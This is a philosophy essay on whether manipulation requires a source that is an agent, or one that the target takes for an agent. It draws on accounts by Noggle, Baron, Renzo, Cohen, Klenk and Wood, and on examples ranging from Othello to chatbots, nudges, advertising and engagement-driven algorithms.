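# Must a source of influence be an agent, or be taken for one, in order to manipulate?

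## What would it mean for manipulation to require standing?

Moral philosophers use the word "manipulation" for a way of influencing what people think, feel or do that differs both from giving them good reasons and from forcing them. In everyday speech, the word applies widely. Friends manipulate people, and so, it seems, do advertisements, markets, social media feeds and chatbots. Only some of these have intentions, and only some seem to have them to the people they influence. This raises the question of what the source of an influence must be, and what its target must take it to be, for the influence to count as manipulation. Here the source is whatever exerts the influence, whether or not it is an agent, and the target is the person influenced. The answer affects whom people may blame, when consent is valid, and what a law against manipulation should forbid.

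### Between persuasion and coercion

Philosophers usually place manipulation somewhere between rational persuasion and coercion. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) retells an early illustration from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King's 1986 book on informed consent. A physician wants a patient to take a drug that he needs. She could convince him with medical reasons or coerce him. Instead, she lets him see that she will be upset if he refuses, and he takes the drug, still unconvinced, to stay on good terms with her. He could have refused, though it would have been awkward. Faden, Beauchamp and King classed such in-between cases as manipulation. *Online manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022) quotes Allen Wood's formula that manipulation "influences choice without quite removing it".

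Placing manipulation between argument and force doesn't define it, because plenty of harmless influence also lies there. Someone who dresses up for a job interview hopes to make an impression that one day's clothes can hardly justify, but it would be odd to call that manipulation. Noggle sorts the attempts at a fuller definition into three rough groups.

One family of accounts holds that manipulation bypasses or impairs the target's reason. Subliminal advertising would be a clear example if it worked as popularly believed, because the words "Drink Coke" would move the viewer without entering her deliberation. Guilt trips and nagging enter deliberation, so a definition modelled on the subliminal case excludes most of what people ordinarily complain about as manipulation. Some versions therefore require less than a complete bypass. Massimo Renzo, for instance, argues that manipulators exploit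 the target's ability to act on reasons and cause it to fall short. A much-discussed branch of the family identifies manipulation with hidden influence.

Trickery accounts extend the idea of deception. A liar tries to cause a false belief, and on these accounts a manipulator tries to cause a faulty mental state of any kind, such as guilt out of proportion to the offence or attention fixed on a minor feature of a choice.

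Pressure accounts model manipulation on nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail. The influencer makes refusal unpleasant, though less so than coercion does. Most defenders of these accounts claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate, and because trickery and pressure look so different, several philosophers define manipulation as trickery or pressure. In a 2025 book, Shlomo Cohen goes further and denies that any set of necessary and sufficient conditions could capture the concept.

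These disagreements concern how the influence works, which is a separate question from what its source has to be. Jongepier and Klenk leave intention out of their comparison of definitions because whatever one says about a manipulator's intentions will presumably hold for a coercer's as well.

### Agency, attribution and credibility

Shakespeare's *Othello* is the standard example in this literature, and Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* treats it as a paradigm. Othello, a general, trusts his ensign Iago, who secretly hates him and sets out to convince him that his wife Desdemona is sleeping with his lieutenant, Cassio. Iago drops hints, pretends to be reluctant to say more, and warns Othello against jealousy while feeding it. He also gets hold of a handkerchief that Othello gave to Desdemona and plants it in Cassio's lodgings. When Othello learns that Cassio has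 it, he takes this as proof and kills Desdemona. Iago's wife, Emilia, reveals what her husband has done only after the killing.

Iago acts on intentions. Othello takes him for someone with intentions, in particular a loyal friend, and believes him. Each of these three facts corresponds to a different claim about what manipulation requires. Under the agency condition, only a source with intentions or motives can manipulate. Under the attribution condition, a source manipulates only if the target takes it to be an agent. Under the credibility condition, a source manipulates only if the target gives weight to what it says or shows.

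The attribution and credibility conditions both concern how the target sees the source. A source has "standing" when the target takes it to be an agent or to be credible, so manipulation requires standing if either condition is true. The agency condition concerns what the source actually is, so it could be true without manipulation requiring standing, and vice versa.

Iago satisfies every condition, so his success cannot show which of them matters. Othello gives the handkerchief enormous weight even though he takes it for a piece of cloth, so a thing can be credible without anyone attributing agency to it. People can also recognize a source as an agent without finding it credible. A parent whose teenager nags for a new phone knows that a person with a purpose is behind the nagging, and may buy the phone without believing the claims about what everyone else in the class has.

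The attribution condition must also specify what it means to "take" a source for an agent. It could mean believing that the source has a mind, or only responding to it as people respond to one another, without that belief. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, mentions someone who feels grateful to a care robot, and such gratitude need not depend on a belief that the robot has a mind. Requiring the belief excludes many more cases than requiring only the response.

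Nobody seems to defend the attribution condition as a general requirement. A non-exhaustive literature search turned up no defender, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions none. The condition has to be pieced together from what several accounts imply about their central cases. Radim Belohrad, for example, writes that the manipulator "always projects intentions that differ from her real intentions", which works only if the target attributes some intentions to the source. Gregory Whitfield's similar definition, on which the influencer's method obscures her intentions and makes them deniable, implies less than it may appear to, because intentions are best hidden when the target doesn't suspect that anyone is influencing him. Emotional blackmail lends some support, because a threat to sulk works only on people who think the source is capable of sulking.

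These considerations still fall far short of a general condition because they cover only particular tactics. A subliminal message, the main example in bypassing accounts, would need no attribution. The credibility condition is initially somewhat more plausible, at least where manipulation is trickery. Claudia Mills describes the manipulator as offering bad reasons disguised as good ones, and the disguise has failed if the target gives the reasons no weight.

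### Four kinds of source

Whether a source is an agent and whether the target takes it for one are independent questions, and every combination of answers occurs.

| | The target takes it for an agent | The target does not take it for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| The source is an agent | Iago advising Othello | Whoever set a default option |
| The source is not an agent | A chatbot that its user treats as a friend | A misleading mark on the pavement |

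The agency condition allows manipulation only in the upper row, and the attribution condition only in the left-hand column. Together they allow only Iago in conversation. The attribution condition excludes Iago planting the handkerchief, since Othello sees no one behind it. It may also exclude an employer who enrols staff in a pension scheme unless they tick a box, or a cafeteria manager who puts the salad at eye level, because the staff and diners may never think that anybody arranged things for them. If the manager manipulates such diners, the attribution condition is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no consensus on when such arrangements, known as nudges, are manipulative, so they cannot settle the matter alone. The planted handkerchief is stronger evidence against the condition, because almost nobody would want to say that Iago stopped manipulating Othello whenever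 he left the room.

With chatbots the position is reversed. *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* (2026) describes current chatbots as mimicking human talk without the moral and rational capacities that genuine respect between persons requires. People are still prone to treat chatbots as human, and the article adds that the chatbots' design appears to encourage this. Their marketing encourages it too. According to *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), major AI companies sell their systems as "agents" that can "think" and "act" on their own, while users increasingly hand over emotional labour and decisions to them.

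Putting the chatbot in the lower row is easier to dispute than putting Iago in the upper one. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) argues for the lower row. It holds that agency implies an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, the possibility of acting otherwise and a moment of conscious decision. An AI system, it argues, gets its "intentions" from outside, and its outputs result from developers' decisions. The point about outside origin looks weak by itself, because a salesman on commission also gets his targets from someone else yet can still manipulate.

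Whether a chatbot counts as an agent depends largely on how demanding a notion of agency one adopts. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) collects several less demanding notions, including the ability to perceive an environment and act on it autonomously in pursuit of a goal. Many current systems meet that standard. Whether such behaviour amounts to having intentions or motives, as the agency condition requires, remains open. Readers who think it does can move the chatbot up a row and replace it with a recorded voice that a caller mistakes for a live one, which is still a case of something taken for an agent without being one.

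A mark on the pavement that happens to mislead passers-by has no intentions, and nobody thinks it does. If it can manipulate them, then manipulation requires neither agency nor the attribution of agency. Otherwise, we still have to explain whether this is because the mark has no intentions or because nobody attributes any to it.

### Manipulating and being manipulated

"Manipulation" can name something that a source does or something that happens to a target. Klenk, who takes this point about such words from Ian Hacking, complains that philosophers have written almost entirely about what the source does. He argues that we learn almost nothing about what makes Othello's belief manipulated from an account of what makes Iago a manipulator. The belief need not look different from any other, or even be false. If Desdemona had really been unfaithful, Othello could still have objected to how he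 came to believe it. Klenk proposes that manipulated behaviour is behaviour that an injustice explains, in the relevant sense. His account is target-centred because it defines being manipulated without starting from what a manipulator does.

Klenk tries to loosen the tie between manipulating and being manipulated by imagining a version of *Othello* in which Iago turns out to be a cyborg. He suggests that whatever is wrong with Othello's state of mind would still be wrong with it. This seems right, and it counts against extending the agency condition to being manipulated. It does not count against requiring standing, however, because the new version changes only what Iago is. Othello still believes him and takes him for an honest friend. A test of the attribution condition would have to change Othello's view of Iago and leave the rest of the plot alone.

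If Othello had laughed at Iago's hints, Iago would still have behaved manipulatively, although he would not have succeeded in manipulating anyone. A standing condition that requires the target to find the source credible is therefore implausible for manipulative attempts. It could plausibly apply only to successful manipulation.

Philosophers who debate free will use "manipulation" in yet another sense. They imagine a neurosurgeon or a supernatural being who reprograms all or most of a person's mental states. Incompatibilists, who hold that nobody could act freely in a universe where earlier events determine everything, argue that living in such a universe is relevantly like being reprogrammed this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such reprogramming global manipulation, to distinguish it from the ordinary kind, and Jongepier and Klenk describe the examples as "much crasser"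 than everyday ones. Victims of ordinary manipulation are usually thought to keep a good deal of control and still make voluntary decisions.

Whether manipulation requires standing depends heavily on whether wholesale reprogramming counts as manipulation. The neurosurgeon's victim may be asleep throughout and never learn that the neurosurgeon exists. Counting such cases would refute the attribution and credibility conditions far too easily, since reprogramming does not work through anything the victim perceives, hears or considers. The conditions are worth discussing only for influences like charm, exaggeration, guilt trips and planted evidence.

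### Blame, consent and regulation

Much of the agency condition's appeal comes from its link to blame. People commonly reserve blame and praise for those who can form intentions, and Jongepier and Klenk observe that manipulation always seems to provide a reason for one or the other. In the introduction to their volume, they point out that once Emilia exposes the plot against Othello, everyone knows whom to be angry at, whereas people misled by a feed or a voice assistant typically feel confused, powerless or tired.

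Defining manipulation without reference to intention would change whom people try to hold responsible. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* recommends such a definition because it allows the algorithm itself to count as the manipulator. On this view, the intentions of particular engineers are no longer the main concern, and companies must take proper precautions before they release such systems. The conclusion about companies is sensible, but it does not strictly depend on calling the algorithm a manipulator. Ladder manufacturers, for example, have a duty to make their products safe even though ladders do not manipulate people. The wider concept would add a description of the harm that companies must guard against.

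The agency condition also creates a difficulty about consent. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines the validity of a patient's consent. There is some evidence that patients choose an operation more readily when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% fatality rate. Suppose one surgeon cites the survival rate to steer her patient, and another cites it only because that is the figure printed in the hospital leaflet. Both patients are influenced in the same way, but under the agency condition only the first surgeon has manipulated anyone. So if manipulation is what invalidates consent, the patients differ in whether they have validly consented. One could avoid this result by giving up the agency condition, or by saying that framing effects damage consent whether or not they amount to manipulation.

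Defenders of nudging sometimes point out that a surgeon has to frame a patient's odds one way or another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with the case of Jones, who is riding to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into one another. He deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable does not excuse him. The example shows that intention bears on what Jones did wrong, but it leaves open whether his rival suffered anything that an accidental shove would not have inflicted. That question may matter more for consent, because consent concerns the state of the person who gives it.

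Lawmakers face the same choice when they draft a prohibition. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) quotes the text of the European Union's AI Act that the European Parliament adopted in 2023. That text would have banned AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques if the aim or "effect" is to seriously distort how people behave and significant harm results or is likely to. The word "effect" covers outcomes nobody intended, while "purposefully" suggests a source with intentions. Because people do not consciously perceive subliminal techniques, such techniques hardly require them to take anything for an agent.

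The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a definition that experts often use: manipulation is influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding. This definition requires the source to have a goal but sets no condition on what the target thinks the source is. If a regulator also required the target to take the source for an agent, hidden defaults and subliminal messages would not count as manipulation, but a chatbot that passes for a friend still could. If the regulator instead required the source to be an agent, the person who set the default could count as a manipulator, but the chatbot could not unless it had intentions of its own.

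## Must a manipulator intend anything?

Marcia Baron argued in 2014 that manipulation has a mental element, the criminal lawyer's term for the state of mind that an offence requires. Someone who takes another person's umbrella thinking it is her own, for example, has not stolen it, because she lacks the state of mind that theft requires. On Baron's account, a manipulator intends to get another person to do something, and in how she goes about it she has too little concern for him as an agent, that is, as someone who makes up his own mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Baron's phrase for this state of mind, "a combination of intent and recklessness".

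Intent and recklessness can each occur without manipulation. A doctor who wants her patient to take a drug, and explains why he should, has the intent but isn't reckless. A dinner guest who tells bitter stories about his divorce in front of an engaged couple may be careless about their feelings, but he isn't trying to get them to do anything.

### Goals and norms

The positive half is easy to satisfy. A cat that cries outside the bedroom until its owner gets up to feed it has a goal and pursues it by influencing a person. A chess program that offers a pawn to lure its opponent's queen out of position has a goal in at least some sense. If intent were the only mental requirement, any source that pursues its goals by influencing people would meet the agency condition.

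The word "insufficient" makes the negative half of Baron's account harder to meet. Concern is insufficient when there is less of it than there ought to be. The cat has no concern for its owner's deliberation, but its concern isn't insufficient, because cats owe nobody such concern. On this reading, having goals isn't enough to make something a manipulator, because it must also be the kind of being that ought to respect other people's agency and can fail to do so.

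"Insufficient concern" could mean only less concern than would protect the target, just as a bridge can be insufficiently strong although bridges have no duties. But then the cat, the chess program and everything else without a mind would have too little concern, and the negative half would no longer separate any of these sources from one another. Baron's earlier work also favours the more demanding reading. In 2003, she described manipulativeness as a vice in Aristotle's sense, an excess in how far and by what means a person tries to influence others. Someone who won't even try to stop a drunken guest from driving home has the opposite vice. Only a being with a character can have a vice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this vice cannot define manipulation by itself, because someone who keeps pressing good arguments on a person who has asked him to stop also goes to excess,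 but isn't manipulating anyone. Even if that is right, Baron still has a moral failing in mind.

The agency condition therefore has a weaker version, which requires only that the source have goals, and a stronger version, which also requires that the source be subject to norms. Defenders of the condition have to say which version they mean, because many animals and some machines could satisfy the weaker version but not the stronger.

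### How thin the intention can be

Baron does not require manipulators to intend their act as manipulation. Suppose a father sighs on the phone about spending another Christmas alone, intending to get his daughter to come home. He may never think of this as manipulating her. On Baron's account he can still be doing so, because he intends her to visit and takes too little care over how he brings that about. Baron adds that a manipulator can even be unaware of having the intention.

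Kate Manne weakens the intention requirement further with the example of Joan, who thinks that some of her relatives neglect her and gives them lavish presents. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's retelling, the gifts are plausibly a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, even though Joan has no conscious intention of doing so. Manne later suggests that people can behave manipulatively even while consciously intending not to.

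Joan's case is evidence against requiring a conscious intention, but much weaker evidence against the agency condition, which also allows for motives. An attempt needs an aim, so anyone who calls the gifts an attempt to cause guilt already grants that Joan has that aim and denies only that she notices it. Her later behaviour could support this. Suppose the relatives loved the gifts, felt no guilt and still never visited. If Joan then lost interest in giving, she was probably after the guilt, or the attention it would bring her. If she went on giving just as happily, she was probably only generous, and the charge of manipulation would fail even if one or two of the relatives had felt guilty.

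Those who insist on conscious intention can deny that Joan manipulates anyone. It is harder to deny this of young children, who sometimes seem manipulative before they can form the complicated intentions that some theories require. A four-year-old who howls in the supermarket until her father buys sweets wants him to buy them, but she need not have any view about his reasons or state of mind. She easily meets the positive half of Baron's account. The negative half is a problem, because it would be strange to hold that a four-year-old owes her father respect for his deliberation.

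The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar difficulty about people who manipulate others out of habit or as part of a personality disorder. It allows that childhood and some disorders may reduce blame, but calls it counterintuitive for a theory to imply that such people cannot act manipulatively. If this is right, a source may need an aim but need not be fully answerable for how it pursues that aim. The weaker version of the agency condition fits these cases better than the stronger one.

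### Leading someone astray

Another way to defend the condition is to require a more specific intention. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle 1996) begins with eight cases that seem to have little in common. In one, a swindler poses as a policeman. In another, Satan reminds the fasting Christ that he could turn stones into bread. In a third, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's students supposedly paid attention only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. Noggle proposes that the influencer in each case is trying to lead someone astray.

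Noggle spells out the metaphor with ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones that are relevant to their situation. Desires should match what a person believes she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the circumstances and draw attention to what matters in them. Someone acts manipulatively when they try to move another person's beliefs, desires or emotions further from these ideals. In one of Noggle's examples, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat. It is Gretel's turn, but Hansel sulks to get Chinese food. He is trying to make his preference weigh more with her than he knows it should. He isn't deceiving her about the preference itself, because she already knows what he wants.

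People disagree about which emotions are appropriate and which facts are relevant, so the definition has to specify whose ideals count. Noggle chooses the influencer's view of what is ideal for the target, for two reasons. First, he draws a parallel with lying. A person who asserts what he believes to be false is lying even if it turns out to be true, and likewise a person who tries to lead someone off what he believes is the right path is manipulating even if he is wrong about the path. Second, a rule against manipulation is of little use to people who can't tell whether they are breaking it, and the influencer is in the best position to know what she is attempting. Noggle concludes that an action is manipulation "if and only if the relevant intention is present".

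Noggle also defends the definition by pointing out that the same technique can be manipulative in one setting and harmless in another, so no list of forbidden techniques could separate the two. Skinner's students used conditioning to give him a desire that wasn't based on any reason he recognized, whereas a therapist may use it to bring a patient's desires into line with the patient's own judgement. Likewise, a speaker who describes starving children in vivid detail may be playing on a listener's emotions or may be trying to make him feel as sad as the facts warrant.

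This is a good argument against defining manipulation by technique, but it doesn't establish that intention is what distinguishes the two cases. Skinner ended up further from the ideal and the patient closer to it, so the actual direction of the influence distinguishes them just as well. Intention is needed only when people are wrong about whether they are moving others toward the ideal. Noggle accepts that, on his definition, a racist who sincerely thinks fear is appropriate and stirs it up in others does not manipulate them, although he may be doing something worse. He accepts the same about a child who sulks because she believes her wishes matter more than other people's, and about an advertiser who believes his own advertisement.

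Noggle's definition also makes manipulation hard to detect. To know whether Smith manipulates Jones by making him angry, we would have to know how angry Smith thinks it is rational for Jones to be, how angry he thinks Jones already is, and what effect he expects to have. Noggle concludes that people should examine their own intentions rather than rely on blaming others. He treats acting manipulatively, rather than being manipulated, as the basic notion. Anyone who follows Klenk in separating the two could accept Noggle's definition and still deny that being manipulated, as Othello is, requires someone to meet it.

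### The racist principal and the egotist

Werner (2024) gives the most detailed criticism of this approach in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*. Werner changes Noggle's racist into a school principal who talks down to a student from an oppressed group. The principal wants her to feel afraid because he thinks fear will remind her of her proper place. In a second version, he also wants to stop her from thinking clearly, since he considers unthinking obedience ideal for her. He believes he is leading her towards her ideal condition, so by Noggle's definition he isn't manipulating her. Werner finds this implausible, especially in the second version, which resembles what other philosophers regard as a paradigm of manipulation.

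Werner then imagines Egon, who values only the satisfaction of his own desires and is convinced that other people's attitudes are ideal whenever they serve him. Egon lies, flatters and plays on emotions, but as long as he acts in his own interest he never leads anyone away from what he considers ideal for them, so by the definition he never manipulates anyone. Werner places him at the extreme end of a spectrum that includes ordinary self-serving judgements about what is good for others. The more selfishness distorts someone's view of other people's good, the less often the definition counts him as a manipulator, although one would expect it to do so more often.

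The definition also seems to count too much as manipulation. Suppose that professional habit leads the racist principal to be helpful and informative, although he still thinks it best for the student to remain uneducated. By his own standard he is moving her away from her ideal condition, so Werner argues that Noggle must call his helpfulness manipulative. Noggle could reply that manipulation requires an attempt to lead someone astray, whereas the principal is only acting from habit. This reply seems fair in that case, but it works less well if the principal deliberately teaches her in a moment of sympathy, knowing that he is acting against his own view of her good.

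Werner's most original objection concerns people who want to follow Noggle's advice and examine their own intentions. Under the definition, an influencer must go by ideals she endorses and also ask what is ideal for the other person. She may learn nothing about his good if she only imagines herself in his place with her own values unchanged, but if she adopts all his values, the ideals are no longer hers. A plausible answer must lie in between, but the definition can't settle where, because it doesn't specify which beliefs about another person's good are correct. Werner draws an analogy with a biography of David Hume in which nothing corresponds to Hume's life. At some point we have to stop taking the biographer's word that the book is about Hume. Similarly, the principal's beliefs about what is good "for" his student may really be beliefs about his own power.

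In 2018, Noggle suggested using the influencer's ideals to judge whether someone is guilty of acting manipulatively, and objective ideals to settle questions of public policy, such as whether doctors may use nudges. Werner replies that this leaves two notions of manipulation with no systematic link between them, and that observers would still struggle to detect the kind that matters for blame.

A better defence of the agency condition gives up Noggle's standard but still requires a mental state. Werner leaves room for this, noting that an account can require a guilty mind without treating it as sufficient. The helpful principal is at most a counterexample to the claim that the intention to lead astray suffices for manipulation, and the agency condition makes no claim about sufficiency. The cruel principal and Egon show that an intention to lead people away from what one considers ideal for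 them isn't necessary. But both men still intend to influence people, and both take far too little trouble to find out what is good for those people. Werner mentions the possibility that this lack of diligence is part of what manipulativeness is, and cites Baron, who finds arrogance in the manipulator's assumption that other people's decisions are hers to make. Baron's account is therefore compatible with the cases that count against Noggle's.

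This defence implies that people can manipulate without knowing it, which Noggle wanted to rule out, but the implication seems acceptable. Laws against negligence apply to people who don't realize they are being negligent, and those laws still serve a purpose because people can take more care. Similarly, an egotist may be unable to see that his view of others is distorted, but he can ask them what they want.

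### Mistakes and means

Noggle's 2025 theory, the Mistake Account, moves the emphasis from the manipulator to the influence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory treats manipulation as influence that operates by inducing a mistake. In trickery the mistake is a faulty mental state, while in manipulative pressure it is an akratic choice, a choice against one's own better judgement. For example, a parent makes an akratic choice by giving in to nagging for a phone while still thinking that the child shouldn't have one. Since trickery and pressure both induce mistakes, the theory covers them with a single definition.

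Pressure may not always work this way. Another parent might sensibly decide that an evening's peace is worth the price of a phone. She has not acted against her better judgement, but the child may still have manipulated her.

Inducing a mistake does not require intention. A mark on the pavement, fog or a badly printed timetable can lead people to make mistakes, and a theory that required nothing more would wrongly count all of these as manipulation. The version of the theory that Noggle published in 2020, as Werner summarizes it, requires intention because it defines manipulation as an attempt to induce a mistake. Werner also reports that Noggle regarded this version as an extension of his 1996 account rather than a revision of it. Only the word "attempt" therefore requires the manipulator to be an agent, and one could replace it with some other way of excluding cases like fog while keeping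 the rest of the theory.

Intention is harder to remove from Massimo Renzo's account, also from 2025, because it appears there twice. Renzo holds that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons for action, and that they do so in order to make those people fall short. The targets may fail to do what they have reason to do, or may do it for the wrong reason.

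Renzo connects this definition to Kant's prohibition on treating people merely as means. On his view, manipulators use their targets' capacity to reason for their own ends, rather than switching it off. Othello weighs evidence, draws conclusions and acts on them, and Iago's plan depends on his doing so. The account also covers manipulating people for their own good. If Irving plays on Tonya's emotions to keep her from returning to an abusive partner, he serves one of her goals, but Renzo argues that he still imposes on her his own end of making sure she reaches it.

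Renzo's account gives the agency condition a rationale that Noggle's parallel with lying does not, because only something with ends can use a person as a means to them. Fog, for example, can mislead a walker without using her. But it doesn't follow that everything we call manipulation involves being used. Someone who thinks that sources without ends can also manipulate people will say that Renzo has described only the worst kind of manipulation. To rule this out, he would have to show that unintended cases lack something essential to manipulation, and not only that they lack the wrong of using someone.

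### Operating a person like a mechanism

All these accounts look for a condition that every case of manipulation meets. Cohen's (2025) account of what "manipulation" means, in the chapter *An Elusive Concept*, makes the agency condition look like the wrong kind of claim. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Cohen regards manipulation as a cluster concept, which applies to things according to how closely they resemble the clearest cases. A metaphor he calls "mechanification" holds the cluster together. We see an influence as manipulation when it seems apt to describe it as operating a person like a mechanism.

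Several features make the metaphor apt. One is the intention to influence someone in this mechanical way. The influence may also get into the target's head, exploit psychological vulnerabilities, lack transparency, have effects the target doesn't want, or depart from what people would expect in the situation. No set of these features is both necessary and sufficient, and many of them come in degrees. Iago's influence on Othello has them all. An influence with no intention behind it lacks one feature, but might make up for this by having the others to a high degree.

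On this view, intention counts towards manipulation but isn't required for it. This would explain why philosophers readily agree about Iago but disagree about Joan, and why the pavement mark, which has hardly any of the features, seems a poor candidate. However, the view is in some tension with its central metaphor, because operating a mechanism suggests an operator. A defender of the agency condition could argue that the metaphor is apt only when somebody, or something with aims, is operating the mechanism. Cohen's list of features counts against this reading but doesn't refute it. A refutation would need an example of an unintended influence that people naturally see as the operation of a mechanism.

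Cohen's forthcoming *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation* argues that no wrong-making feature, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case of manipulation. Cohen counts many harmless ways of easing social awkwardness as manipulation, including the use of non-rational influence to calm a person's insecurities. If he is right, the analogy with theft is much weaker, because theft requires a guilty mind on account of being an offence, and manipulation is often innocent. This will be less persuasive to those who think that "manipulation" ordinarily expresses disapproval, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as a reason to doubt that a morally neutral definition captures everyday usage.

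Cohen's view has the practical drawback of drawing no sharp boundary. We can use it to judge that an unintended influence is further from the clearest cases than Iago is, but not to settle whether a borderline source manipulates or merely resembles a manipulator.

### Manipulation and accident

Much of the support for the agency condition rests on a simple argument. Suppose a hostess glances at her watch while her last guest is talking, and he is embarrassed and goes home. She may have manipulated him if she did it to get rid of him, but not if she only wanted to know whether to take her medicine. Her glance and his embarrassment are the same in both cases, and only her purpose differs. On this argument, then, manipulation can't be distinguished from accident without reference to intention.

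An example from Joel Rudinow makes the argument more appealing. A malingerer who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward pretends to be suicidal in front of a police officer. The officer believes him and asks the hospital to admit him. The psychiatrist on duty is not fooled, but the hospital's rules oblige her to comply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is correct to say that the malingerer has manipulated the psychiatrist too, though in a different way, since she has no false belief or misplaced emotion. If the officer had made an honest mistake about a patient who was not pretending, the same rules would have required her to admit the patient, but nobody would have manipulated her. The malingerer's plan therefore does seem to make the difference here. Noggle, however, hesitates to call such cases manipulation and prefers "maneuvering", because the malingerer changes the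 victim's circumstances rather than the victim. He compares the difference to that between herding cattle and riding a horse. If he is right, the example supports the view that maneuvering requires intention but does not settle whether manipulation does.

The hostess example shows that intention can separate manipulation from accident, but not that only intention can. A fire caused by an electrician's careless wiring, for example, is neither arson nor a chance event like a fire started by lightning. To block the argument, an opponent of the agency condition needs a similar middle category for influence that nobody intended but that isn't an accident.

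Carelessness is one candidate to replace intention. Klenk's account relies on it, holding that manipulators are indifferent to whether their influence reveals reasons to the target. But like Baron's "insufficient concern", carelessness may apply only to beings that ought to take care. If so, an account that replaces intention with carelessness still requires an agent, and possibly a more sophisticated one than the cat.

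The other candidate is the history of the influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries different content, notifications and layouts on a platform's users and keeps whatever increases some behaviour, such as buying a product. It might settle on a trick that no designer thought of. Nobody intended the trick, but it is not there by accident, because the algorithm kept it for its effect. A child may likewise keep sulking because sulking has worked before.

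An account built on this idea, such as the explanatory condition, must not count the hostess who only wanted to know the time, the pavement mark or the fog as manipulative. It must still cover one-off manipulations such as Iago's use of the handkerchief, which had no record of success and which he tried because he expected it to work. It must also avoid relying on intention without acknowledging it. Somebody chose purchases as the behaviour for the algorithm to increase, and a defender of the agency condition will say that the result looks like manipulation because of that person's aim. An opponent of the condition therefore needs a case in which an influence persists because it works on people, though nobody at any stage wanted it to.

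## Can there be manipulation without a manipulator?

Allen Wood thinks there can be. In the 2014 essay *Coercion, Manipulation, Exploitation*, he claims that markets and the institution of advertising manipulate people, although neither has mental states. If he is right, the agency condition is false.

### Markets and advertisers

Wood describes coercion and manipulation from the victim's side. Harrison (2015), in *Manipulation*, explains that for Wood a person is coerced when he doesn't choose what he does, or chooses it only because he has no acceptable alternative. Manipulation is subtler, because it makes some alternatives less attractive without removing them. Neither description mentions who or what is responsible. Harrison gives the example of a tree that the wind blows onto him, which pins him to the ground as firmly as if somebody had pushed it. Wood's account is therefore influence-centred,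 because it defines manipulation by what the influence does to the target's beliefs, desires, emotions or choices.

But making an alternative less attractive can't be enough for manipulation. When frost ruins the orange harvest, the price of orange juice goes up and some shoppers buy apple juice instead, though orange juice is still on the shelf. It would be odd to say that the frost manipulated them, or that the market did by passing on the cost, because a higher price is a good reason to buy something else. If markets manipulate people, they must do it in some other way.

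Advertising is a more promising example. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith compared its target to a man "assailed by demons" who fill him with a passion for silk shirts one day and chamber pots the next. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Arrington argued in 1982 that advertising very seldom manipulates its audience, and Michael Phillips argued in 1997, citing a large body of empirical evidence, that critics vastly overestimate its power. Even if advertising isn't powerful, Wood's argument requires only that some of it manipulates, which Phillips accepts.

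Baron replies that it is advertisers who manipulate people. She also holds, and Harrison agrees, that where there is no coercer, "force" is a more natural word than "coercion". Her reply is convincing for a single advertisement, since the people who wrote it and paid for it wanted to sell something. It is less convincing for advertising as a whole. Suppose thousands of firms each suggest that their product will cure some small unhappiness, and people who grow up among these suggestions learn to go shopping whenever they feel low. No advertiser aimed at that general habit. Baron could answer that the habit is a by-product, like the noise of a motorway, and that harmful by-products are not manipulation. This seems right unless the effect on people helps to explain why the institution works as it does.

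A similar dispute has arisen about computer systems. In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, Benn and Lazar (2021) discuss the use of AI to target people with interventions based on their data. They argue that the charge of manipulation is stronger against the structure of this influence than against dealings between one party and another. This claim is about where the moral problem lies, so one could accept it and still hold that only people manipulate.

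Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson challenge Baron's reply more directly. In their chapter *Manipulative Machines* (2022), they develop a definition of manipulation that doesn't mention intentions. They summarize it in the post for Cardiff University, where they imagine an engineer who builds an algorithm to show people videos and advertisements that interest them, as measured by viewing time and clicks. After some training, it shows American users of every political persuasion extreme right-wing videos urging insurrection, together with advertisements for guns. Some users like the videos, while others find them repulsive but can't stop watching. Something seems to have manipulated at least the second group, though the engineer had no idea this would happen. Nobody in the example corresponds to Baron's advertiser, unless wanting to show people interesting videos makes someone a manipulator.

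### Falling short of an ideal

If manipulation doesn't require intention, something about the influence itself must make it manipulative. Anne Barnhill offers a definition of this kind, which she reached through an earlier one that did mention intention. Her workshop draft, *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, starts from Noggle's idea that manipulators try to move people away from ideals for belief, desire and emotion. She thinks the idea is nearly right and illustrates it with two examples. A homeowner bakes cookies before an open house because the smell will make visitors more inclined to buy. A baker puts cookies in an open window because the smell will bring in passers-by. Barnhill regards only the homeowner as manipulative, because the smell of cookies is a poor motive for buying a house but an acceptable one for buying cookies.

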